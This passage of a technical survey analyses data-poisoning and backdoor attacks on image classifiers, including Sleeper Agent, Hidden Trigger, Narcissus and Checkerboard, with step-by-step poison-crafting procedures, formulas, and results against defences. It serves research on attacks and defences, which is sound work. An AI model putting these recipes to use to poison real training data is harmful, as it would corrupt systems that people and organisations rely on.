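where $\phi$ gives the features and $a(j)$ is the number of the source image that poison $j$ currently imitates. If the pairs stayed the same, the poisons would fit those particular frogs and one position of the patch. The attack therefore starts from the base images and repeats these steps:

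1. Draw $K$ new source images at random and stamp the trigger on each of them at a random position.
2. Pair each poison with the patched image nearest to it in feature space, using each patched image once.
3. Take one gradient step that brings the poisons closer to their partners, and clip every colour value to within $\varepsilon$ of the base image.

The nearest-partner rule spreads the poisons over the region of feature space that the patched frogs occupy, so a few poisons can represent many possible patched frogs. When the victim trains a new last layer with the poisons labelled "plane", the decision boundary shifts so that much of this region is on the plane side. Clean frogs have different features and mostly stay on the frog side.

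This reasoning holds only if the victim reuses a network that the attacker also has and changes little more than its last layer. On CIFAR-10, Saha and colleagues used a simplified AlexNet and ten random pairs of classes. For each pair, they retrained the last layer to tell the two classes apart, using 1,500 clean images per class and 800 poisons. The trigger covered 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture, and $\varepsilon$ was 16. Before the attack, the network classified 99.3% of patched source images correctly, so the patch alone caused few errors. After the attack, it classified 18.2% of them correctly. Clean accuracy fell from 100% to 97.1%, a larger loss than in most poisoning experiments.

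The conditions favoured the attacker, since there were more than half as many poisons as clean images in the attacker's class. With only two classes, every misclassified patched frog also counted as a success. The attack did less well on larger problems. In an ImageNet experiment with 20 classes and 400 poisons, it succeeded on 69.3% of patched images from one chosen source class. The rate fell to 30.7% when the trigger had to work on images of any class, because the poisons then had to represent a much more varied set of pictures.

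Hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. On pairs of ImageNet classes, Saha and colleagues compared Hidden Trigger with BadNets-style poisons, which show the patch and have wrong labels. With 100 poisons, the victim's accuracy on patched source images fell to 43.7% with the hidden trigger and 42.4% with the visible one. With 400 poisons, it fell to 21.4% and 22.3%. Raising the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 32 also made little difference, lowering accuracy on patched images only from 46.0% to 42.2%. Patch size mattered much more. Accuracy was 63.0% with a patch 15 pixels wide and 11.8% with one 60 pixels wide, partly because a large patch can cover the object itself.

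The attack was less effective when the victim retrained more of the network. In a version that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50.4% with one layer retrained and 64.6% with three. Like Feature Collision, the attack is therefore poorly suited to victims who train from scratch.

### Sleeper Agent: a hidden trigger for training from scratch

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, kept the hidden trigger but replaced the feature collision with gradient matching. Witches' Brew computes the gradient of the loss on one mislabelled target image. Sleeper Agent computes it for many patched images of the source class and averages the results. The attacker's loss is

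$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(T(x), \theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the distribution of source-class images. In practice, the attacker estimates its gradient from $K$ training images $s_1, \dots, s_K$ of that class:

$$g_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} g\big(T(s_k),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The attacker then adjusts the poisons to minimise the same cosine objective as in Witches' Brew, with $g_{\text{adv}}$ in place of the single target's gradient. The poisons never contain the trigger, but training on them changes the weights in roughly the same way as training on patched frogs labelled "plane" would.

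This can work for a whole class, even though Witches' Brew does much worse with several unrelated targets, because patched frogs share the patch, the true class and the wrong label. A single change in the weights can therefore affect all of them. Averaging the gradients also reduces the parts specific to individual photographs, which would not help with new ones.

The method makes two further changes to Witches' Brew. The first is to choose the base images with the longest gradients instead of choosing them at random, since poisons with short gradients have little influence on the weights. The second is to retrain the surrogate while making the poisons. A surrogate trained only on clean data differs from the victim, whose network also learns from the poisons. The full procedure is as follows:

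1. Train a surrogate on clean data.
2. Select the images of the attacker's class with the longest gradients, up to the poison budget, and add random perturbations within the bound.
3. Take 250 steps of signed Adam on the perturbations, lowering the cosine objective.
4. After every 50 of these steps except the last 50, retrain the surrogate on the data with the current poisons and continue with the new weights.

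The four rounds of retraining make this much slower than Witches' Brew. Each round lasts 40 epochs, so the surrogate trains for 200 epochs in total, including its initial training. The 250 steps on 500 poisons process only as many images as two and a half epochs.

The attacker needs similar training data to build the surrogate and must be able to choose which images to alter, but does not need the victim's weights. In the main experiments, though, the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim.

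### Results on CIFAR-10

Souri and colleagues chose each pair of classes, the source and the attacker's, at random. They used 500 poisons (1% of the training set), $\varepsilon = 16$ and a coloured 8 by 8 pixel trigger, and trained each victim from scratch for 80 epochs with random crops and flips. On ResNet-18, the victims classified 85.27% of patched source images as the attacker's class. Their average clean accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for networks trained on clean data, and accuracy on clean images of the source class fell by less than one percentage point. The attack success rate was 72.92% on MobileNetV2 and 75.15% on VGG11.

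The gradient matching alone did not produce this result:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trigger always in the bottom right corner | 19.25% |
| Trigger at random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and choice of images | 63.49% |
| Random positions, retraining and choice of images | 85.27% |

The table shows that combining retraining with the choice of images is better than using either alone. It does not show which matters more, because each figure has a standard error of 3 to 6 points. Souri and colleagues also found that, during the victim's training, the poisons' gradient matched the attacker's much more closely in the full attack than in the version with a 33.95% success rate. Retraining the surrogate eight times instead of four brought almost no further gain (86.48%).

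The attack weakens quickly when the attacker can alter fewer images or has to keep the changes smaller:

| Poisons, with ε = 16 | Success rate | ε, with 500 poisons | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.71% | 8 | 37.32% |
| 100 | 49.76% | 10 | 55.75% |
| 250 | 72.48% | 12 | 63.31% |
| 400 | 81.44% | 14 | 78.03% |
| 500 | 85.27% | 16 | 85.27% |

Souri and colleagues tested smaller bounds because other researchers had found that people can detect poisons at $\varepsilon = 16$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the trigger still works on more than a third of the images on average. How serious a threat this is depends on whether the attacker can tolerate failed attempts at test time.

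The poisons can come from any class, not only the attacker's. When Souri and colleagues chose the images with the largest gradients across all ten classes, the attack succeeded 41.90% of the time with 500 poisons and 66.51% of the time with 1,500. A victim who checks only one suspicious class could therefore miss poisons in the others.

The attack transfers less well to architectures that the attacker did not use. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded only about 30% of the time on other networks. An ensemble of surrogates without any retraining did better:

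| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, with retraining | not tested | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 | 70.30% | not tested | 46.48% |
| Four networks of the other two architectures | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, including the victim's architecture | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

The ensembles that exclude the victim's architecture average 58.4% in the second row and 53.6% in the third. The first average somewhat overstates how well the attack transfers, because ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18 and the attack did much better on ResNet-18 than on VGG11. Poisons made on a single VGG11 succeeded 57.47% of the time on ResNet-18, nearly twice the rate for poisons made on ResNet-18 and tested on VGG11.

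### The comparison with the two earlier attacks

Souri and colleagues also ran all three attacks on the same random class pairs, with 500 poisons, $\varepsilon = 16$ and victims trained from scratch. On ResNet-18, Sleeper Agent succeeded 78.84% of the time, Hidden Trigger Backdoor 3.50% and Clean-Label Backdoor 2.78%. Results on MobileNetV2 and VGG11 were similar.

The comparison fairly tests which attack threatens a victim who trains from scratch under this bound, but it is weaker evidence of how the two older methods perform in their own settings. Saha and colleagues designed Hidden Trigger Backdoor for a known network with a new last layer, so its failure here is expected.

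The result for Clean-Label Backdoor is harder to interpret, because that attack does target from-scratch training. Souri and colleagues made its patch transparent enough to satisfy the bound, which the original attack did not have to meet. They also used the code of Schwarzschild and colleagues, whose re-creation of the original experiment puts a single patch in the lower right corner. If the comparison kept that placement, the attack would be expected to fail, because Turner and colleagues found that random crops and flips made a one-corner trigger useless. A four-corner trigger, shown at full strength at test time, might have done considerably better. Yang and colleagues' 23.12% for Clean-Label Backdoor in its published settings is consistent with this, although Sleeper Agent reached 61.3% in their test.

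### What an average over class pairs hides

Souri and colleagues report that Sleeper Agent fools the classifier on almost all patched images in some trials and on very few in others. The success rate was above 95% in most trials but averaged about 85%, so some trials must have gone very badly. The paper attributes the variation partly to the classes, since some contain large objects that dominate the picture even when it carries a trigger.

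The size of the spread follows from another of their experiments, in which each of 24 runs had its own random trigger and class pair. The average success rate was 82.05%, with a standard error of 5.80 points. The standard deviation between runs was therefore

$$5.80 \times \sqrt{24} \approx 28 \text{ points}$$

As a hypothetical example, if 20 runs succeeded on 95% of images and the other 4 on 20%, the average would be 82.5% and the standard error 5.8 points, almost the same as the published figures. An attacker targeting one particular pair of classes would then have either a nearly perfect backdoor or a poor one.

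Testing each network on more images does not reduce this uncertainty. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and if sampling them were the only source of uncertainty, a success rate of 85% would have a standard error of about 1 point. The published standard error is nearly 6 points, because the class pair and the training run affect the result much more than the choice of test images. An experiment with one class pair and thousands of triggered images can look precise and still be a poor estimate of the average success rate.

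With the same budget and bound, Sleeper Agent scored 85.27% on ResNet-18 in the main experiment and 78.84% in the comparison with older attacks. On VGG11 it scored 75.15% and 86.60%. Because two measurements of the same attack can differ by 11 points, a gap of that size between two attacks may not show that one is better. Testing competing attacks on the same class pairs, as Souri and colleagues did in their comparison, removes much of this noise. Yang and colleagues' 61.3% is for cars as the source class and airplanes as the attacker's class, so it is not directly comparable to an average over random pairs.

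## Backdoors that rely on trigger design or choice of images

Clean-Label Backdoor, Hidden Trigger Backdoor and Sleeper Agent start with an arbitrary trigger and adjust each poison separately until the victim learns the trigger. SIG, Narcissus and Checkerboard instead rely on finding a trigger that networks learn easily, and Wicked Oddities relies on choosing which images carry the trigger. In these four, the attacker adds the trigger to some planes without changing their labels, and later adds it to any other picture, such as a frog or a cat, to get the prediction "plane".

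### SIG: stripes across the whole picture

SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi proposed in 2019, covers the picture with vertical stripes. In a picture $W$ pixels wide, the colour values in column $j$ change by

$$v(j) = \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{W}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the strength of the stripes and $f$ is the number of waves across the picture. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* uses $\Delta = 40$ and $f = 6$, so on CIFAR-10 the stripes repeat every 5.3 pixels and a colour value changes by up to 40. The attacker needs no surrogate, and making the poisons takes a fraction of a second. Random crops and flips, which made the one-corner patch of Turner and colleagues useless, only shift the stripes sideways.

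With 2,500 poisons, or 5% of the training set, SIG's stripes succeeded on 98.08% of triggered images on a ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues measured 92.5% with 500 poisons in the attack's published settings. When they allowed only 20 poisons and weaker stripes ($\varepsilon = 10$), the rate fell to 0.36%.

### Narcissus: a trigger that already resembles the class

A trigger such as stripes on images of planes has nothing to do with the class, so the network must learn the connection entirely from the poisons. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that an arbitrary trigger on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images becomes effective only when about 70% of the class carries it. Their attack instead computes a trigger that a network already tends to associate with the attacker's class.

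The attack also needs less data than earlier ones. Clean-Label Backdoor, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent all use a surrogate trained on images from every class. Zeng and colleagues consider a victim who builds a face recognition system from photographs that many people send in. An attacker can alter their own photographs but can't see anyone else's, and may not know who else is in the dataset. The attack works as follows:

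1. Collect outside images for a similar task, such as faces from the web. Their classes need not overlap with the victim's.
2. Train a surrogate on these images, with the attacker's class added as one more class.
3. Find one pattern $\delta$ that makes the surrogate more confident in the attacker's class when added to any of that class's images.
4. Add the pattern to a few images of the class and submit them with their correct labels.

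Write $X$ for the attacker's images of the class and $\theta$ for the surrogate's weights. The third step is then

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x + \delta,\, \theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

Clean-Label Backdoor perturbs each plane image separately to maximise a classifier's loss, which makes the planes harder to recognise. Narcissus adds a single pattern to all the plane images to minimise that loss, so the pattern becomes a strong signal for the plane class.

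Zeng and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, the resulting classifier gave the attacker's label to 85.81% of triggered images from any class, while earlier clean-label attacks reached at most 1.72%.

Re-tests on CIFAR-10 disagree widely. Han and colleagues measured 91.2% on a ResNet-18 with 500 poisons, using the original code and default settings. Yang and colleagues measured 50.1%, also on a ResNet-18 with 500 poisons, in what they describe as the published settings. With 20 poisons and $\varepsilon = 10$ they measured 0.53%, and making the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time raised this only to 0.97%. The low figure at 20 poisons may come from the tighter bound, since the attack depends on a strong trigger. The choice of class or details of the surrogate might explain the gap between 91.2% and 50.1%. Random variation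 between training runs does not, since the standard deviation over the ten runs of Han and colleagues was only 0.1 points.

A trigger optimised in this way could also fool a network trained only on clean data, because it is close to an adversarial example that works on many images. A fair test should therefore include the trigger's success rate on such a network.

### Wicked Oddities: an ordinary trigger on selected images

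*Wicked Oddities* (2024) notes that research on backdoors concentrated on the trigger and mostly ignored which images should carry it. Earlier work had proposed choosing images with a high loss, a large gradient, or many forgetting events, in which the network learns to classify an image correctly during training and later misclassifies it.

All three favour images that are hard for the network to recognise from their content, which makes it more likely to rely on the trigger. Clean-Label Backdoor perturbs images to make them harder to recognise, whereas an attacker who selects images looks for ones that are already hard.

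The method works with any trigger, and Han and colleagues tested three on ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. The attacker poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the attacker's class:

| Trigger on the selected images | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch, as in BadNets | 89.70% | 94.67% |
| Second picture blended into the image | 93.83% | 94.71% |
| SIG stripes | 93.72% | 94.51% |

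Selection seems to help the patch a great deal. Turner and colleagues put a patch on 1,250 unselected images and exceeded 50% success for only one class. With SIG, the 93.72% reached with selection is barely higher than the 92.5% that Yang and colleagues measured with 500 unselected images. The stripes may already be so strong at that budget that the choice of images makes little difference. Neither comparison is exact, because the experiments come from different papers. The triggers also share no perturbation bound, since a patch completely replaces the pixels under it.

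### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

Yang and colleagues asked which faint pattern stands out most from the natural variation of photographs. They describe a picture as a list of brightness values and use a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how strongly each pair of values varies together across natural images. The trigger adds $\alpha\delta$ to the picture, where the entries of $\delta$ lie between −1 and 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength. For a linear measurement of the picture, they compare the squared shift that the trigger causes with the ordinary variation of that measurement. The best possible measurement gives a ratio of

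$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so suppose two of them each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the trigger brightens both, $\delta = (1, 1)$ and $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is about 1.05. If it brightens one and darkens the other, $\delta = (1, -1)$ and the value is 20. The two changes are the same size, but the second is rare in natural pictures, so it is much easier to detect.

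An attacker without data does not know $\Sigma$. Yang and colleagues therefore replace $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a general assumption that each pixel resembles the pixels directly above, below and beside it. If $g_i$ is the trigger's value at pixel $i$, the attacker maximises

$$\lambda \sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2, \qquad -1 \le g_i \le 1$$

where the first sum covers all pairs of direct neighbours and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each term of the first sum is at most 4, which happens when one neighbour is 1 and the other −1. A chessboard achieves this for every pair at once, so the best trigger is

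$$g_{u,v} = (-1)^{u+v}$$

for row $u$ and column $v$, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The only other solution swaps the light and dark squares.

The proof depends on the assumption about neighbours. If diagonal neighbours count for more than about half as much as direct ones, stripes one pixel wide score higher than the chessboard. A pattern that stands out statistically is also not necessarily one that a network learns, so Yang and colleagues compared several patterns with 20 poisons and $\varepsilon = 10$:

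| Pattern | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.01% |
| Chessboard with squares of 2 by 2 pixels | 33.93% |
| Chessboard with single-pixel squares | 95.72% |

SIG's broader vertical stripes reached only 0.36% under the same limits. Such stripes are less distinctive because natural pictures contain many gradual changes over five or six pixels. The theory does not explain why horizontal and vertical stripes, which score the same on a square picture, have success rates that differ by 26 points.

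The 95.72% success rate comes from five runs on ResNet-18 with "airplane" as the attacker's class. Twenty poisons are 0.04% of the training set, and clean accuracy did not fall. As the attacker's class varied across all ten classes, the success rate ranged from 90.35% to 96.78%, a much narrower range than Clean-Label Backdoor's. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data assigned the attacker's class to only 5.20% of images with the trigger, so the backdoor comes from the poisons. A single poison gave a success rate of 74.41%. On a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs more training data, 20 poisons reached only 35.77%.

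Under the same limits, the best of seven rival attacks with a perturbation bound reached 10.18%, and four stayed below 1%. This comparison favours Checkerboard because the budget is far below what most of the rivals need. With 500 poisons and each attack in its published settings, Checkerboard reached 100%, but SIG and four others also exceeded 90%, so Checkerboard's main advantage is that it needs so few poisons.

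### Checkerboard against 19 defences

Yang and colleagues ran 19 published defences against the default attack, and none reliably removed the backdoor or found the poisons. Methods that retrain or repair the network typically left the attack's success rate between 94% and 98% on CIFAR-10. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual features within a class, found none of the 20 poisons. ASSET, which tries to give poisons a higher loss than clean images, found a quarter of the poisons but also flagged 38.53% of the clean images. These failures may be due as much to the very small number of poisons as to the pattern.

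Simple image processing worked much better. The chessboard changes at every pixel, so anything that removes the finest detail also removes the trigger:

| Processing of the images | Clean accuracy | Success, single-pixel squares, 20 poisons | Success, 2 by 2 squares, 100 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (σ = 1) | about 93.1% | 0.67% | 70.84% |
| JPEG compression, quality 85 | 92.4% | 0.64% | 47.54% |
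| Removal of the highest frequencies (8 by 8 block) | 94.4–94.9% | 0.55% | 47.91% |

The last column shows an attack adapted to the processing, with a coarser chessboard and five times as many poisons. Doubling the strength of this trigger at test time raised its success to more than 92% against all three kinds of processing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not fundamental. That is true for an attacker who expects the processing, but the attacker has to choose the pattern before the victim trains, and the default trigger fails against a filter that does not reduce the victim's clean accuracy.

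### Two meanings of "benchmark"

The success rates in this field come from two kinds of test, both of which researchers call benchmarks. One measures whether an attack works under strict limits on the attacker, and the other measures whether a defence can remove a strong backdoor.

Tests of defences often poison a large share of the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* poisons 10% of the data for BadNets and for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture, and 5% for the clean-label attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* uses a default of 10% for ten attacks, four of them with clean labels. By that paper's definition, 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, so a clean-label attack at that rate would poison every image in the target class. But the undefended networks kept an average clean accuracy of 89.78%, compared with 91.19% without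 poisons. Poisoning a whole class should lower accuracy more than this, because Turner and colleagues found that the network then misclassifies that class's clean images. The clean-label attacks probably used fewer poisons, so the nominal rate is an unreliable guide to how many they used.

Wu, Chen and colleagues released BackdoorBench in 2022 to try to make such tests comparable. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, it offers shared code and a standard protocol for running attacks and defences on several datasets and networks. An expanded version from 2025 covers more attacks, defences and networks. Besides clean accuracy and attack success, it reports robust accuracy (the share of triggered images that still get their true label) and combined scores for defences. But set-ups still varied in 2025, when Abad and colleagues found large differences in protocols, metrics and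 assumptions.

The attack of Turner and colleagues shows how far apart the two kinds of test can be. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* reports a success rate of 99.92%, while the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which allows 500 poisons and $\varepsilon = 8$ for victims trained from scratch, reports about 1%. Two results from other papers lie between them:

| Poisons | Limits on the poisons | Success rate |
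|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | ε = 8 for the adversarial perturbation, corner patterns at full strength | 99.92% |
| 500 | published settings, as re-tested by Yang and colleagues | 23.12% |
| 500 | ε = 16 for the whole poison, patch included, as tested by Souri and colleagues | 2.78% |
| 500 | ε = 8, in the strict benchmark | about 1% |

The number of poisons is one clear difference. In the re-test from *Incompatibility Clustering*, doubling the poisons to 1,000 made the attack much stronger with "airplane" as the attacker's class, but not with "deer". The 99.92% result was also for "airplane", with five times as many poisons as the strict benchmark allows.

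The other clear difference is how visible the trigger is. A bound of 8 appears at both ends of the table, but in the 99.92% experiment it covers only the adversarial perturbation. The attacker then adds a 3 by 3 pattern at full strength in all four corners, where anyone looking through the airplane pictures would see it on half of them. If the limit of 8 applied to every colour value, the same pattern would be barely visible and much harder for the network to learn.

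No experiment varies these settings one at a time, so how much each contributes to the gap is unknown. The experiments also differ in other ways. Schwarzschild and colleagues' code re-creates the attack with a patch in one corner, which random crops and flips can disable, while the 99.92% experiment uses all four corners. The strict benchmark averages over three architectures and 100 trials, while the 99.92% comes from one ResNet-18 and one class. Across papers, a larger budget does not always mean a higher success rate. SIG reached 70.50% at the nominal 10% on a small 16-layer network, but 98.08% at 5% on ResNet-18.

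A study of defences needs a backdoor that works. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, for example, counts a repair as effective if it brings the attack's success rate down to 10% or less, so an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would meet that threshold before any repair. The success rates such a study reports without a defence show that the researchers planted a working backdoor, but they are poor evidence of what an attacker could achieve with a few hundred inconspicuous images.

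## Attacks on a group of images or on overall accuracy

A targeted attack causes an error on one test image, and a backdoor causes errors only on images to which the attacker adds a trigger. Other attacks aim to cause errors on many unaltered images. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi et al., 2020) orders attacks by how much of the test data they aim to affect, from targeted attacks to availability attacks, which lower accuracy on the whole test set. It introduces the subpopulation attack, which falls between these two and causes errors on one group of similar images, such as green cars, without changing the model's other predictions.

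### The group and the damage

The attacker defines the group with a filter function $h$, which gives 1 for images in the group and 0 for all others. Write $\hat{y}(x, \theta)$ for the class that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts, $\theta_c$ for the weights after clean training and $\theta_p$ for the weights after training on the poisoned data. The target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group:

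$$\Pr[\hat{y}(x, \theta_p) \ne y \mid h(x) = 1] - \Pr[\hat{y}(x, \theta_c) \ne y \mid h(x) = 1]$$

The collateral damage is the same difference for images with $h(x) = 0$. A good attack causes high target damage and little collateral damage with few poisons. Jagielski and colleagues measure both kinds of damage on test images that the attacker has never seen, so the attack has to work on the group as a whole. Any wrong prediction counts. This is easier to achieve than success in earlier sections, where the model has to predict the class the attacker chose.

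The attacker can only add images to the training set, and does not know the victim's weights or the rest of the training data. The attacker has other labelled images from the same source, knows the loss function and, in most of the tests, knows the architecture.

The paper gives two ways to choose a group. FeatureMatch uses annotations that are finer than the class labels, such as the colour of a car or the age of a person in a photograph. ClusterMatch needs no annotations:

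1. Train a surrogate on the attacker's own images.
2. Record the output of the surrogate's last layer for each image, and compress it to 10 numbers that keep as much of the variation as possible.
3. Sort the images into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places 100 centres and assigns each image to the nearest one.
4. Pick a cluster that suits the attacker's aims and is easy to attack.

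A new image belongs to the group if it is closer to the centre of the chosen cluster than to any other cluster's centre. Clusters from the last layer worked better than clusters of raw pixels. On a small CIFAR-10 network, average target damage for the five most damaged groups was 32.7% with last-layer clusters and 18.7% with pixel clusters.

### Making the poisons

The basic method is label flipping. If the group has $m$ images in the attacker's data, the attacker takes $\alpha m$ of them and adds them to the training set, all with the same wrong label. The attacker chooses the label that gives these images the highest loss.

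The poisons are ordinary photographs with wrong labels, so this is not a clean-label attack. Jagielski and colleagues call it extremely stealthy because the poisons are few and follow the distribution of the training data. The images do follow it, but anyone who looks at a frog labelled "ship" can see the mistake. The attack therefore needs a victim who accepts labels from outsiders without checking them.

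Two further methods start from the flipped labels and then change the pixels. One uses influence functions, which require an approximation of the matrix of second derivatives that makes exact attacks on deep networks so expensive. The other, gradient optimisation, avoids the matrix by assuming that the poisoned model is only one training step away from the clean one. Let $G_a$ be the gradient of the loss on images of the group with the wrong label, and $G_p$ the gradient of the loss on the poisons. The attacker adjusts the poisons to maximise

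$$G_a \cdot G_p$$

This is similar to the objective of Witches' Brew, but it uses a plain dot product, which grows with the gradients' length as well as their alignment. The perturbation is also unbounded, so the pixels can take any valid value.

Jagielski and colleagues tested these two methods only on UTKFace, a set of face photographs that their networks classified by gender. When the victim trained only the last layer of VGG-16, a large convolutional network, and $\alpha$ was 1, average target damage was 8.4% with label flipping, 15.5% with gradient optimisation and 38.6% with influence functions. Influence functions took 5.4 hours on average, compared with 40 seconds for gradient optimisation. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, gradient optimisation caused less damage than label flipping (18.2% against 23.5%), and influence functions were too slow to run.

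### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues split the 50,000 training images in half. The victim trained on 25,000, and the attacker used the other 25,000 to find clusters and make poisons by label flipping. They attacked a small convolutional network trained from scratch and a VGG-16 that others had trained on ImageNet and the victim fine-tuned. The table gives the target damage for the most vulnerable of the 100 clusters:

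| Victim | Clusters | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, clean accuracy 80.3% | worst one | 23.6% | 34.8% | 53.5% |
| | average of worst five | 16.3% | 32.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-16, clean accuracy 86.3% | worst one | 42.6% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| | average of worst five | 29.4% | 61.6% | 62.7% |

The best-known figure is the 74% for VGG-16, which the paper's introduction attributes to 126 poisons, or 0.5% of the training set. It is the highest result among 100 clusters, and the paper gives no average over all of them. The estimate is also rough, because a cluster with 126 of the attacker's 25,000 images should contain about 50 of the 10,000 test images, which gives a standard error of around 6 percentage points. Choosing the highest of many noisy results also tends to overstate the effect.

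The attack is less precise than the damage percentages suggest. The five worst clusters of VGG-16 with $\alpha = 1$ have about 180 images each in the attacker's data, which corresponds to about 72 test images. Target damage of 61.6% therefore means about 45 additional errors inside the group. Collateral damage averages only 1.3%, but across the other 9,900 or so test images that is about 129 errors, some of which may be ordinary variation between training runs.

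The attack also depends on knowing the victim's architecture. When the attacker made the clusters with a ResNet-50 instead of a VGG-16, average damage for the five worst clusters fell from 61.6% to 15.7% at $\alpha = 1$. Jagielski and colleagues did not attack a ResNet-18, and there seems to be no later published test on that network. The attack's results therefore can't be compared directly with those of Witches' Brew or Sleeper Agent, which come from a more accurate network trained on twice as much data.

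### An impossibility result and its assumptions

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithms cannot resist this attack. The proof assumes that there are two possible labels, that the data consist of $k$ groups that do not overlap, and that the learner is given each image's group. The learner gives every image in a group the label most common among that group's training images, which minimises training errors.

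The attacker finds the smallest group and adds a copy of each of its images with the opposite label. If the group had $a$ images with one label and $b$ with the other, it now has $a + b$ of each. The vote is tied, and the learner can do no better than guess which labels are true. One more poison would settle the vote in the attacker's favour. Since the smallest of $k$ groups holds at most $n/k$ of the $n$ training images, $n/k$ poisons are enough to force a tie.

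Real groups vary in size, so the attacker often needs far fewer poisons. If the smallest group makes up a share $w$ of the distribution, it will very probably contain fewer than $2wn$ training images. With 1,000 images, five groups and a smallest share of 1%, about 20 poisons are enough, instead of the 200 given by the general formula. The paper gives the probability of this as 99.3%, using an exponent of $-wn/2$. The exponent should be $-wn/3$, from the standard Chernoff bound, which guarantees only about 96%, although the exact probability in this example is above 99%.

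The argument depends on whether a deep network decides locally in this sense. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and some very large linear models do, but for neural networks this is a conjecture with some empirical support. The CIFAR-10 results fit it only partly. With as many poisons as clean images in a group, a strictly local learner would be right about half the time on every cluster, whereas the small network's accuracy dropped by 35 points on its worst cluster and by less on the rest. Even at $\alpha = 2$, no group fell to 0% accuracy. The proof also covers only automatic defences. A victim with carefully checked test images from every group could notice the damage, and a person looking at the poisons could see that the labels are wrong.

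### Why some targets are easier than others

If images in a cluster are treated alike by the network, they should also be easier to attack together. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with Witches' Brew, which loses strength quickly when the same poisons must serve several targets. They ran 24 attacks on 30 images from a single cluster and 24 on 30 random images of one class, each with 500 poisons and $\varepsilon = 16$:

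| Choice of the 30 targets | Best attack | Average of best 10 | Average of all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images of one class | 30.0% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| One cluster | 95.1% | 26.4% | 13.4% |

The paper reports that clustering improved results by a factor of 2.35 among the ten most effective attacks and by 86% overall. Much of this comes from one cluster on which nearly every target changed class. Without the best attack in each row, the overall averages would be about 9.8% with clustering and 6.2% without, a smaller gain. Clustering probably helps because similar images with the same wrong label have similar gradients, so one change in the weights shifts the predictions for many of them, as it does for patched frogs in Sleeper Agent.

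Similarity within a group only partly explains how susceptible it is to poisoning. Rose, Suya and Evans (*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, 2023) studied how a group's position relative to the rest of the data affects its susceptibility. They used linear support vector machines, for which good attacks are easier to compute, on 1,430 artificial datasets with two features and on UCI Adult, a table of US census data. For each group, they searched for the smallest set of poisons that made the model misclassify at least half of it.

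When the two classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack. When they were well separated, the difficulty varied widely. In one such dataset, the easiest group that they show took poisons equal to just over 5% of the clean data and the hardest almost 36%. Rose and colleagues compared four possible explanations: the size of the group, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and the quantity

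$$\min_{\theta' \in \Theta_h} L(\theta') - L(\theta_c)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the clean training data and $\Theta_h$ is the set of candidate models that misclassify at least half of the group. Only this loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty, and it did so on both kinds of data. It measures how much the loss on the clean data must increase for a model to misclassify at least half of the group. One group can require twice as many poisons as another of similar size and distance from the boundary, even when both are classified perfectly, because clean images around it keep the boundary from moving.

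These were linear models with two classes, and the attacker could insert points with any features, so the results do not apply directly to clean-label attacks on ResNet-18. For single CIFAR-10 images, the closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues (posted in 2025, revised in 2026). They measure vulnerability as the shortest step that changes a clean network's prediction to the attacker's class, which is also an estimate of how far the model must move. Unlike the loss difference, this measure ignores how much that move would increase the loss on the clean data.

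Their other predictor, how consistently clean networks classify an image correctly during training, can distinguish easy targets from hard ones even when the finished network's confidence is nearly the same for both. In gradient matching attacks meant to make networks classify airplanes as birds, the most consistently classified airplanes had an average final confidence of 99.85%, and the attack succeeded on 46.8% of them. A less consistently classified set had an average final confidence of 99.99%, and the attack succeeded on 90.5%.

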